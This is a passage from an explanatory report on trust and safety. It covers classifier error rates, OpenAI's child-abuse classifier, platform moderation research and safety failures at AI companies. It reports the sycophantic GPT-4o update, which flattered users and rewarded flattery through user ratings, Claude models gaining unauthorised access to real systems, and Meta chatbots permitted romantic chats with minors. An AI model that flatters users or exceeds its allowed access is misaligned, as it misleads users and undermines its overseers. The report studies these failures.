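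This happens because prohibited images are rare. If 10,000 of the million were prohibited, the same classifier would make 9,500 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, so about 91 per cent of its flags would be right. On a test set with equal numbers of prohibited and harmless images, the figure would be 99.9 per cent. A classifier's precision is the share of its flags that are right, and its recall is the share of prohibited images it catches. Recall is 95 per cent in all three cases, but precision depends heavily on how common prohibited images are among uploads.

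If the company banned everyone whose image the classifier flagged, it would punish about ten innocent people for every guilty one (assuming one image each). Human reviewers can prevent most of these mistakes, but at 30 seconds a flag, checking 1,095 flags takes about nine hours. A platform with 100 million uploads a day would need more than a hundred full-time reviewers for this rule alone. The platform could reduce the workload by flagging only the images the classifier scores highest, but it would then miss more prohibited images.

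Reviewers make mistakes too. If they judge 98 per cent of the flagged images correctly, they will confirm 93 of the correct flags and about 20 of the wrong ones. About 18 per cent of the people punished will then have done nothing wrong, so the company needs an appeals process, preferably with a different person reviewing the decision. Appeals by punished users won't reveal the five prohibited images the classifier missed or the two the reviewers let through. The platform will probably learn of those only if somebody reports them.

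At the chatbot company, a wrong flag can also lead an employee to read an innocent person's private conversation. OpenAI says its experts review material only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse. This greatly limits how much they read, but if flags were as unreliable as in the example, most of what they read would still be innocent.

### OpenAI's child-safety classifier

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images, including images that don't match any known hash. It is free to organisations that OpenAI approves, which must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI describes it as the first widely available classifier that separately signals whether an abuse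 image may be AI-generated.

The center helped OpenAI design, train and evaluate the classifier, using restricted material from past cases. Few outsiders could have contributed as much, because most people cannot lawfully possess the images. OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier. Model cards describe a model's data, tests and known weaknesses, and this one covers tests on a fixed set of images, tests on live traffic and trials by partner companies.

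OpenAI estimated that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct. Reviewers would have fewer images to check, but how much work remains depends on how accurate the existing tool's flags were. Doubling the share of correct flags could mean going from 5 to 10 per cent or from 40 to 80 per cent.

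The partners measured different things. At fal, a company that hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Both figures cover only flagged cases. SafetyKit, a moderation company, measured recall, the share of all relevant cases that the classifier detects, and found that it was 90 per cent for drawings or animations that sexualise children.

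Outside researchers welcomed the model card because makers of these classifiers had published so little. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, say that safety teams can use this information to decide where to set the threshold for flagging and when to involve a human reviewer. They also praise OpenAI for publishing results by age, race and sex, which showed that the main detection signal caught only 61.3 per cent of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups reported.

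If the test images resemble those in circulation, abuse of Black children is more likely to go unnoticed. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to find the cause and demonstrate an improvement. They caution that American racial categories are a poor guide to physical appearance. They cannot tell whether competing classifiers perform better because the other developers have not published model cards.

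ROOST points to further gaps in the model card. The classifier does less well on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. According to the card, precision on a prepared test set can also differ greatly from precision on real traffic, as in the illustrative example, and all such systems need shared, independent tests. The praise is not entirely independent either. ROOST connected the classifier to its own review software at launch, and Camille François, one of Rodriguez's four co-authors on the article, works at ROOST.

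### Penalties, refusals and appeals

When a reviewer confirms that a picture breaks the rule, the photo platform removes it. The poster's penalty usually depends on how serious the case is and what they have done before. Someone who reposted a picture without realising it was private might get a warning, while someone who posted it with the victim's name and workplace might lose their account at once.

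A chatbot company often can't remove a harmful picture, because the user can save it as soon as it appears. The company relies instead on refusing requests, which has little equivalent on platforms. A refusal comes before the harm and applies even to people who have never broken a rule. It also has little consequence for an abuser. Unless the company tracks failed attempts, the abuser can reword the request until something works.

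OpenAI combines refusals with penalties. When someone tries to find child abuse material through ChatGPT, a new warning interrupts the attempt, explains the consequences and suggests where to get help. OpenAI then deletes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours. Further attempts can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI took advice from child protection organisations and from two academics who had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. In 2025, OpenAI described a stricter policy for people who upload such material or ask the model to make it, which was to ban them immediately and report them to the center.

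Many people use a model through another company's app, which adds a layer of enforcement that most platforms do not need. If an app's user tries to make abuse images, OpenAI tells the app's developer, who can ban that user. If the developer lets the problem continue, OpenAI bans the developer. OpenAI encourages developers to attach a scrambled user identifier to each request, so that it can trace abuse to one person and is less likely to disrupt the whole app.

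Appeals carry over fairly easily to account bans. On the photo platform, a user can argue that the picture was a consensual advertisement, and a victim can ask for another look at a picture the platform left up. Refusals are harder to appeal because there is usually no case to reopen. A nurse who cannot get a medical illustration from the image tool will probably rephrase the request or give up, and the company may never learn that its rule was too broad. The company could let users mark a refusal as mistaken, then review a sample of these complaints. Participants in the workshops run by Kelley and colleagues also thought that more automated moderation might require new ways to give feedback and appeal.

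### Organised abuse and shared information

Some abusers work in groups, and banning them one at a time does little good. Investigators look for accounts that share a device, an email address or a pattern of activity. On the photo platform, they might find that twelve accounts threatening to publish intimate pictures belong to one gang. OpenAI has an investigations team that watches for people who open new accounts after a ban.

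A model developer and a platform see different parts of such an operation. The developer might see someone generate fifty fake profile pictures and a script for a blackmailer, without knowing where they will end up. The platform sees the threats but may not know how the gang produced them. Both companies may lack the evidence to act alone.

Companies therefore exchange information. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, keeps a shared database that held more than 2.3 million hashes of terrorist material in early 2024, covering 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts. Lantern, run by the Tech Coalition, another industry group, lets companies share signals about child sexual exploitation, and OpenAI has begun to take part. For AI companies, information about accounts and methods may be more useful than hashes, since their models can keep producing new images. Sharing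 also spreads mistakes, so if the chatbot company passes on a wrong flag, an innocent person could come under suspicion on several services and have no obvious place to appeal.

Platforms publish reports on what they have removed, and many also report to outside bodies. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than 20 million reports in 2024. ROOST warns against treating such totals as measures of abuse, because they depend on how hard companies look for it. A few companies submit the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers submit few or none. The totals may rise if better tools reach more companies, even without an increase in abuse.

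Totals from a chatbot company are even harder to interpret. A million refused requests for intimate images could reflect a million people, a few thousand people trying repeatedly, or a filter that mistakenly blocks requests for swimwear pictures. A platform can estimate how much prohibited material it has missed by checking a random sample of public posts. To do the same, the chatbot company would have to read a random sample of private conversations, most of them innocent.

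### What practitioners report about generative AI

Kelley and colleagues held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025, on child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. The participants came from 15 countries and worked in companies, universities and civil society. They complained mainly about volume. One child-safety expert said that the material to assess was growing by as much as a couple of hundred per cent a year, while resources stayed about the same. Reporting systems were already fragile. In 2023, according to the paper, a single viral meme gave the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children its first day with a million reports. The center coped only because software grouped the copies together, which software cannot do in the same way with a million different generated images.

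Participants also thought generative AI had made abuse easier to commit and widened the range of victims. Making a convincing fake nude used to take time and some Photoshop skill, but participants described teenagers using "nudification" apps. They said teachers and schoolchildren had become targets as well as celebrities. One expert doubted that a platform would respond to an ordinary victim as quickly as it would to Taylor Swift.

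Participants also thought a language model could help their own work by sorting reports, covering languages for which a platform has no moderators, and sparing staff from looking at the worst images. They disagreed about how much of the judgement to hand over. A specialist in hate speech feared that managers would see software handling the obvious cases cheaply, conclude that the remaining ones were trivial, and dismiss the people who understood them. Another participant pointed out that easy cases help train moderators and give them a chance to agree on where the limits are.

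More recent evidence supports some of this caution. CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism, submitted *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* to Meta's Oversight Board in October 2026. The submission gives the example of a juice-box emoji standing for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A model that takes the emoji literally may miss abuse that a moderator who knows the code will recognise. People from the targeted community can help to solve this detection problem.

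The workshops are better evidence of the problems practitioners faced than of what AI will do for them. Google hosted the sessions and employed four of the five authors. The last workshop took place almost two years ago, and several generations of models have come out since. The organisers also asked participants to write an optimistic story in which generative AI reduced harm in their field, which probably accounts for some of the optimism. They acknowledge that the design may have influenced what people said.

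### Models the developer cannot monitor

Several participants worried most about models that anyone can download. A child-safety expert said that the abuse images they had seen were consistently made with widely shared open models, and that offenders worked together to train those models further on existing abuse material. A specialist in hate and harassment had noticed abusers moving to open models as commercial chatbots added safeguards.

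Once someone runs a model on their own computer, most of the platform procedure stops working. The developer does not see the requests, so it has nothing to flag or review. It has no account to suspend, and the user can delete the filter or train the model to stop refusing. If the chatbot company released its image tool for download, it might learn from a victim's complaint what had happened, but it could not use the complaint to stop the next user.

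After release, enforcement falls to the websites that host modified versions of the model, the app stores that sell nudification apps and the platforms where the pictures appear. The photo platform can still remove a fake intimate picture and ban the person who posted it, whichever model produced it. But it can act only on the copies it finds, and the person who made the picture can produce another in seconds.

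## Does trust and safety work on platforms reduce harm?

Online platforms have used rules, filters and bans for about two decades, and researchers have tested some of these on very large numbers of people. The results depend on what the researchers measured. Trust and safety work can reduce the amount of prohibited content, how often people see it, or the harm it causes.

Suppose the photo platform holds ten fake intimate pictures. Nobody has looked at nine of them, and 50,000 people have seen the tenth. Deleting the nine would reduce the prohibited content by 90 per cent, but it would not have prevented any of the views so far. Injury also doesn't depend only on the number of views, since a picture that reaches only the victim's employer may do more damage than one that thousands of strangers scroll past. Researchers can often measure content by counting public posts. To measure exposure,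 they usually need the company's records or software on people's devices, and to measure injury, they have to ask people how they are or look at what happens offline. Most studies therefore measure content or exposure rather than injury.

### Changing what people write

Reddit consists of thousands of forums run largely by volunteer moderators. In 2016 its science forum had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 moderators, who were removing roughly half of newcomers' comments. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a 29-day trial that the moderators helped develop. Software posted the forum's rules at the top of some discussions and not others. The moderators hid this difference from themselves so it could not influence their decisions.

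Across 2,190 discussions, posting the rules raised the chance that a newcomer's comment would comply by about 8 percentage points. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* gives the starting point as 52.5 per cent. Posting the rules also increased the number of newcomer comments by 70 per cent, so Matias acknowledges that the total number of removed comments may have gone up. On these figures, for every 100 newcomer comments made without the rules posted, of which moderators would remove about 48, there would be 170 with the rules posted, of which they would remove about 66. The trial measured the content of comments, and the forum's rules also covered jokes and off-topic remarks, so it did not directly test harassment.

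*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week trial on Twitter with 219,052 users who had written a reply that a classifier judged offensive. Before the reply was posted, half of them saw a message asking whether they wanted to edit it, delete it or send it anyway. That group sent 6.4 per cent fewer offensive replies than the other half, an average of 5.8 each instead of 6.2, and the total number of replies did not fall measurably.

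After seeing the prompt, people sent 69 per cent of the replies unchanged, cancelled 9 per cent and revised 22 per cent. In a sample of the revisions, just over a third were less offensive, while others only put asterisks in a swear word. There were signs of a lasting effect, since about 13 per cent fewer people in the prompted group wrote a fifth offensive reply. But people became less likely to cancel or revise each time they saw the prompt. The trial measured content and covered only English, and all three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

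The timing of such a message may matter. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people one of several messages as they entered a simulated news feed. None of the seven messages significantly reduced engagement with harmful content. Twitter's prompt may have done better because it appeared when a person was about to send something specific, although a simulated feed also differs from Twitter in other ways.

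### Hiding material from readers

Platforms use filters to reduce users' exposure to offensive content. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users each. In the first, the filter acted on a comment only after someone had reported it. Many people had already read it by then, and views of offensive comments fell by 12 per cent. In the second, a classifier scored posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95 per cent.

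Neither filter changed how often people visited, how much they read or wrote, or how many offensive things they posted. The first trial followed users for 30 days after they joined it, and the second for 60. These results are less surprising than the 95 per cent figure suggests, because offensive posts were rare to begin with. The second trial's unfiltered group had only about one view of an offensive post for every twelve members, so removing almost all such views could hardly have changed most users' habits.

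Grüning and Katsaros think secrecy also explains the result, since nobody told the writers that the platform had hidden their posts. Evidence from Facebook fits this explanation. Horta Ribeiro (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used data on 412 million comments to compare those that scored just high enough for automatic action with those that scored just below. When Facebook deleted a comment and told its author, people in threads of up to 20 comments broke the rules less afterwards, even if they hadn't written the deleted comment. Hiding a comment had no significant effect.

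Platforms may also have a financial reason not to filter toxic posts. McCrosky, Stalinski and two colleagues (2022) hid such posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. According to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), the 742 participants had installed a browser extension for the purpose. Those with filtered feeds spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements, and their own posts became less toxic. The Nextdoor trials found neither effect.

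*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes a much larger trial, covering 8 million users, which tested replacing the personalised feed of a TikTok-like Indian platform with random posts. Users shown random posts saw 27 per cent fewer toxic posts, but they also used the platform 35 per cent less, so much of the drop in exposure may have come from seeing fewer posts overall. When they did see a toxic post, they were 18 per cent more likely to share it. Kalra warns that the users who left may do harm on other platforms.

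### Whether people are better off

Reducing people's exposure to toxic posts does not necessarily make them feel better. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 people who used Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit on a computer. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts from some of them. That group's symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary), and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random did not have this effect.

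Participants with filtered feeds also reported more loneliness. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that the filter removed part of people's social lives, because a rude post from a friend still shows what the friend cares about. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. However, the extension hid anything that about a third of raters would be expected to call toxic, which is far more than most platforms prohibit. The trial also measured the health of the people reading the posts, who were not necessarily the ones being attacked.

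*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ways of selecting or ordering posts, most of which promoted material likely to appeal across political divides. The six-month trial, held around the 2024 American presidential election, had 9,386 participants. Hostility towards the other party fell by 0.03 standard deviations. Well-being did not change, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

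Evidence about the targets of abuse is much scarcer. *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the summary of an experiment in which a researcher reported randomly chosen hateful posts to Twitter. Reporting made Twitter more likely to remove a post. It did not change the behaviour of the people who wrote the posts, but the people they had attacked became more active. This suggests that removing posts can help victims even when attackers do not change their behaviour, although greater activity is only indirect evidence of less harm.

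On physical violence, Grüning and Katsaros cite research by Jiménez-Durán and others on Germany's NetzDG, a law that required large platforms to remove illegal posts quickly. The law was associated with fewer hateful posts and fewer hate crimes. Of the evidence, this comes closest to showing that moderation prevents serious injury, but it concerns a legal duty on many platforms at once.

### What happens after a ban

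Companies rarely ban people at random, so researchers compare users' behaviour before and after a ban, preferably alongside similar users unaffected by it. In 2015 Reddit closed several forums, including one for mocking fat people and one for racist abuse. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) listed hateful words typical of those two forums and searched for them in the rest of the year's posts. More of the forums' users left Reddit than expected, and those who stayed used those words at least 80 per cent less. The forums they moved to did not become more hateful. This is good evidence that the ban reduced prohibited content on Reddit, but the people who left may have kept posting it elsewhere.

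Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that set up their own websites, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. The researchers compared the 120 days before Reddit acted against them with the 120 days after. Daily posts fell by 55 per cent in the Trump community and 73 per cent in the incel community, and both attracted fewer newcomers.

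The Trump community also became angrier. Among posts that mentioned its main enemies, the share that were toxic jumped by 42 per cent, then began to decline. But the community was posting so much less that, even if the same jump had applied to every post, it would have produced about a third fewer toxic posts than before. Toxicity in the incel community did not change significantly. These results do not rule out that some members went to other sites, or that a smaller, angrier group is more dangerous.

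Removing a platform achieved less when its users could move to similar sites. On 11 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the far right. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used records from people paid to let a company track their browsing. During the six weeks when Parler was offline, its users' chance of visiting similar sites such as Gab and Rumble on a given day rose by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 on phones. Their total use of fringe social media did not fall significantly. The study measured visits, which are a rough guide to exposure.

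Removing a group's leaders may work better than closing the forum where its members meet. Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, studied six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. Before the removals, the groups' followers saw an average of 4.9 hateful items a day. Afterwards, they saw nearly 0.5 fewer a day. The closest followers saw and wrote more hateful material at first, but this reversed within two months. Both researchers worked at Facebook's owner, Meta, and they measured only what happened on Facebook.

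Following people from one site to another is still hard. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) examines talk of moving from Reddit to its rival Voat, but without matched accounts it cannot establish that particular people moved. Researchers have no consensus on whether bans work, according to *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*.

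### X after the staff cuts

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022. Most of its workers soon left or lost their jobs, including many in trust and safety, and the company disbanded the outside council that advised it on moderation. If trust and safety teams prevent harm, one might expect hate speech to rise after these changes.

Hate speech on X rose after Musk bought the platform. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, searched a sample of English-language posts from the start of 2022 to June 2023 for slurs and used a classifier to discard harmless uses. The weekly number of hateful posts was about 50 per cent higher after the purchase, while posting in general rose by only 8 per cent. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70 per cent. Hickey and colleagues used likes as a stand-in for exposure because they had no record of views before the purchase, and they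 did not measure injury.

These figures cannot show how much of the rise was due to the staff cuts. Hate speech began to increase shortly before Musk took over, when the trust and safety team was still in place. Some users may have expected looser rules and acted accordingly. After the takeover, the company also brought back suspended accounts and later deleted a rule that protected transgender people. Some users left for other networks, which changed the mix of users. Outside events mattered too, including an American election and a boycott of Bud Light over an advertisement with a transgender influencer. The largest spike coincided with the boycott.

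Researchers also could not compare Twitter with an otherwise identical platform that changed owners but kept its staff. If the company had dismissed its moderators for different languages in different months, researchers could have checked whether hate speech rose in each language when its moderators left. Hickey and colleagues had no such comparison, and they say they cannot attribute the increase in hate speech to any particular policy.

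### What moderation costs

The first drawback of trust and safety work is that platforms remove some content by mistake. When Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, it estimated that one or two in every ten of its recent removals may have been wrong. Mistakes can also affect the people a rule is meant to protect. Hickey and colleagues checked 100 posts that their filter had picked out and found that 91 were clearly harmful. The others were typically from people condemning a slur, people reclaiming one that others had used against them, or pornographic accounts, often run by transgender sex workers.

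Appeals correct some mistakes. Platforms can also use milder measures when the classifier may be wrong. For example, someone who receives Twitter's prompt by mistake can still send the reply. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting readers decide whether to open them. A label would do little to help the victim of a fake intimate picture, so milder measures work best for material that is merely unpleasant.

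Accuracy also varies by language and dialect. Hickey and colleagues cite research showing that hate-speech classifiers often misread the dialects of minority communities, whose members report that platforms remove their posts disproportionately. After fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, Meta commissioned a review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. The consultancy found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. It recommended sending Arabic posts to reviewers who knew the dialect. The evidence that moderation works is also limited by language, since the Twitter prompt, the second Nextdoor filter and the X study all covered only English, the language of 31 per cent of posts on X.

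Moderation also shifts some harm from users to moderators. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress and other conditions. It also agreed to provide counselling and tools that muted videos and showed them in black and white. Such tools may make the images easier to bear, but moderators still have to look at them.

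Finally, critics accuse platforms of political censorship. Enforcement is sometimes unequal, but that alone does not prove bias. Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and others reported in *Nature* in 2024 that Twitter users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag during the 2020 election were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the quality. A politically neutral rule could therefore have produced much of the gap, though the researchers could not rule out that bias also contributed.

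Politically mixed panels can help a company check whether a rule looks fair to both sides, but the company still chooses the rule. X, for example, now treats "cisgender", a common term for people who are not transgender, as a slur. Meta responded to accusations of censorship by switching off many of its automated filters, under the slogan "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes". Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later claimed that threats and hate speech had risen fourfold. Meta changed its rules and showed users more political content at about the same time, so this comparison has some of the same problems as the one at X.

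### What can AI developers learn from this?

It is safer for AI companies to copy the methods of the better platform studies than to assume the results apply to their own products. A chatbot company could, for example, show a new warning to a random half of the users who ask for someone's home address, then count how many in each half try again. To learn whether people were injured, it would also need to hear from refuges and victims.

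The platform evidence gives the company some reason to expect that a well-timed warning will deter a few people without driving away the rest, and that the effect will weaken with repetition. It also suggests explaining a refusal instead of quietly giving a worse answer. Both are guesses, because Twitter's prompt reached people who were often just angry, and someone hunting a former partner may be far more determined. The evidence on bans suggests that some abusers will give up and others will move to a rival service or a downloadable model. The number who move will depend on how good those alternatives are.

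Percentages from platforms can be especially misleading for rare and serious harms. Hiding 95 per cent of the offensive posts on Nextdoor spares readers nearly all of them. But if a chatbot blocks 95 per cent of attempts to get someone's address, and each attempt has an independent chance of success, a stalker who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting the address at least once, which may be enough to find the victim.

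The finding that filters made people lonelier probably has little bearing on chatbots, since a chatbot that refuses a request does not hide a friend's post. The X study does not show what would happen if an AI company dismissed its safety staff. None of these studies compared products that had trust and safety work from the start with products that added it later, or rules written with the people affected with rules written without them.

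## What happened at AI companies when safety work was early, late or overruled?

Companies rarely build the same product both with and without early safety work, so most of what outsiders know about the effects of its timing comes from individual releases. Their sources are companies' own explanations, leaked documents and court filings, which sometimes show who knew about a problem before release and what the company did about it.

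### How Anthropic describes its process

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a Safeguards team that works on Claude models from writing rules to monitoring users. Much like a platform's trust and safety department, the team includes specialists in policy, enforcement and threat intelligence, but it also influences how the models are trained.

The team writes the usage policy with help from outside experts in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health, who identify likely problems. It then tests the policy by giving the model difficult requests. During post-training, the team discusses with the training staff how Claude should behave, and passes on advice about self-harm conversations from groups such as ThroughLine, which specialises in online crisis support. Before release, the team tests whether Claude breaches the policy, shows bias or helps with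 weapons or cyberattacks. Afterwards, classifiers check conversations as they happen, and investigators look for patterns across accounts. The account does not mention filtering the pretraining data, which O'Brien and colleagues found to be the most durable way to remove dangerous knowledge.

Anthropic gives a few examples of findings that led to action. Before the 2024 American election, it worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to find out when Claude might give outdated information. It then added a banner directing people to reliable sources on voting. Anthropic does not report changing the model itself, or whether voters were better informed as a result.

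Anthropic also did safety work early on a tool that lets Claude operate a computer. Tests suggested that the tool could help people produce and spread spam, so before launch the company built new ways to detect this and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. But Anthropic gives no figures for spam, so outsiders cannot tell how much these precautions prevented.

A careful process can also miss things. Anthropic has since reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and said it planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Much of the process is also voluntary. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2025) presents this kind of safety work as a way of meeting voluntary commitments.

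### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec discouraged sycophantic behavior. But none of the company's pre-release tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, rather than people whom a chatbot might flatter into bad decisions.

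The update did well on the automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The only warning came from the company's own experts, who talk to each new model before launch. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

The test results were good, but a few people were uneasy about the update. OpenAI released it because the trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The company does not name the person or committee that decided.

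The trial was a poor check because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users' ratings were also part of how the model was evaluated in the trial. If people like flattery, the training will produce more of it and the trial will show an improvement. François and colleagues' argument for several layers of review depends on the layers failing in different ways, and here two of them shared a weakness.

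OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, as a made-up example, that someone asks whether to quit a job tonight. The main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user ratings give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 90 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 5.4. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6.5. Training then makes flattery more likely, although nobody decided that it should.

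User ratings are a form of stakeholder input, and giving them more influence seems to have made the model worse. A rating records what someone thinks of an answer when they read it, so it misses how they feel a month later about having quit a job, for example, or what their family thinks.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Although OpenAI acted late, it could reverse the change quickly because it ran the model on its own computers and still had the old version. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a fault could reach many people in a few days. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could affect mental health, but did not estimate how many people the behaviour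 had harmed.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It did not mention the expert testers, so a reader could have concluded that nobody had noticed anything before the release. OpenAI mentioned them only in its longer account on 2 May.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let some volunteers try new versions earlier. More importantly, it committed to blocking a launch over issues such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the trial results looked good. It also said it was exploring ways to gather broader, democratic feedback, and has since surveyed the public on the Model Spec.

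### Meta's rules on romantic chatbots

Meta's safety staff gave a much clearer warning than OpenAI's testers did. In early 2024, Meta released chatbots designed to be companions. That January, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected in writing to letting adults create romantic companions portrayed as under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should try to block such companions because they sexualised minors.

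These messages became public two years later, when New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed them in a lawsuit against Meta. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report on the filing, describes how the disagreement reached Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. According to a message from February 2024, Zuckerberg thought that companions should not have explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romantic conversations with under-age characters. He apparently agreed with the safety staff on the second point. But according to a summary of a meeting that month, he asked for looser rules than staff had proposed. In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls, and one said that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off.

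This evidence is second-hand. The documents the report describes include no message or memo by Zuckerberg, and Meta accuses New Mexico of choosing them selectively. Still, they suggest that safety staff had the relevant knowledge and used it in time, but lacked the power to decide.

Meta also had more than 200 pages of written rules for its chatbots, which staff and contractors used when building and training the company's AI products. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", although they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries the Reuters story. According to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, so review by an ethicist did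 not prevent the rule allowing romantic conversations with children.

Meta may also have failed to put its own decisions into practice. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included overtly sexualised under-age characters. If Zuckerberg had ruled out romance between adults and such characters a year earlier, the company did not carry out his decision or did not check the result. Meta admitted that it had enforced its policies inconsistently.

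Meta removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and called them erroneous, but it declined to publish the revised rules. In January 2026 it stopped teenagers from using AI companions until a new version was ready. Markey, an American senator who had written to Zuckerberg about AI chatbots in September 2023, complained that Meta changed the rules only once the public could see them.

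The New Mexico case went to trial in February 2026. In March a jury found that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, a total of $375 million. The verdict was about what Meta had told young people about the risks of its platforms, not about the chatbots. A judge then heard further evidence without a jury.

On 6 August the judge ruled that Facebook and Instagram had contributed to a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) has a short section on chatbots. The judge noted that Meta had argued at length that teenagers get around its age checks, yet the company seemed surprised that they did not use its chatbots as intended. The judge thought Meta should have expected people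 to misuse them. The order requires Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots, and to stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate such a conversation with a child.

The order also makes Meta consult the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children about its reporting system. A police commander had testified that about 75 per cent of Meta's reports of suspected child exploitation in New Mexico required a warrant, because nobody at Meta had looked at the material before sending it. Meta must now have a person check reports of new abuse images. It must also answer any reasonable request from the center within 45 days, either by making the change or by explaining in writing why it cannot. Before launching later changes that affect New Mexico, Meta must ask for the center's input and test that the changes work as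 discussed. Arnstein would still call this consultation, because Meta keeps the decision.

The judge also ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, and Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that Meta will appeal. Later in August, Meta agreed to a separate settlement with 51 attorneys general. Meta would pay up to $18 billion over ten years and accept an independent auditor for five, but the California Attorney General's Office says the settlement still needs court approval. Gioino (2026) reports in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* that Torrez was disappointed the settlement did not include New Mexico's direct ban on romantic chatbot conversations with minors.

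### Grok's sexualised pictures of real people

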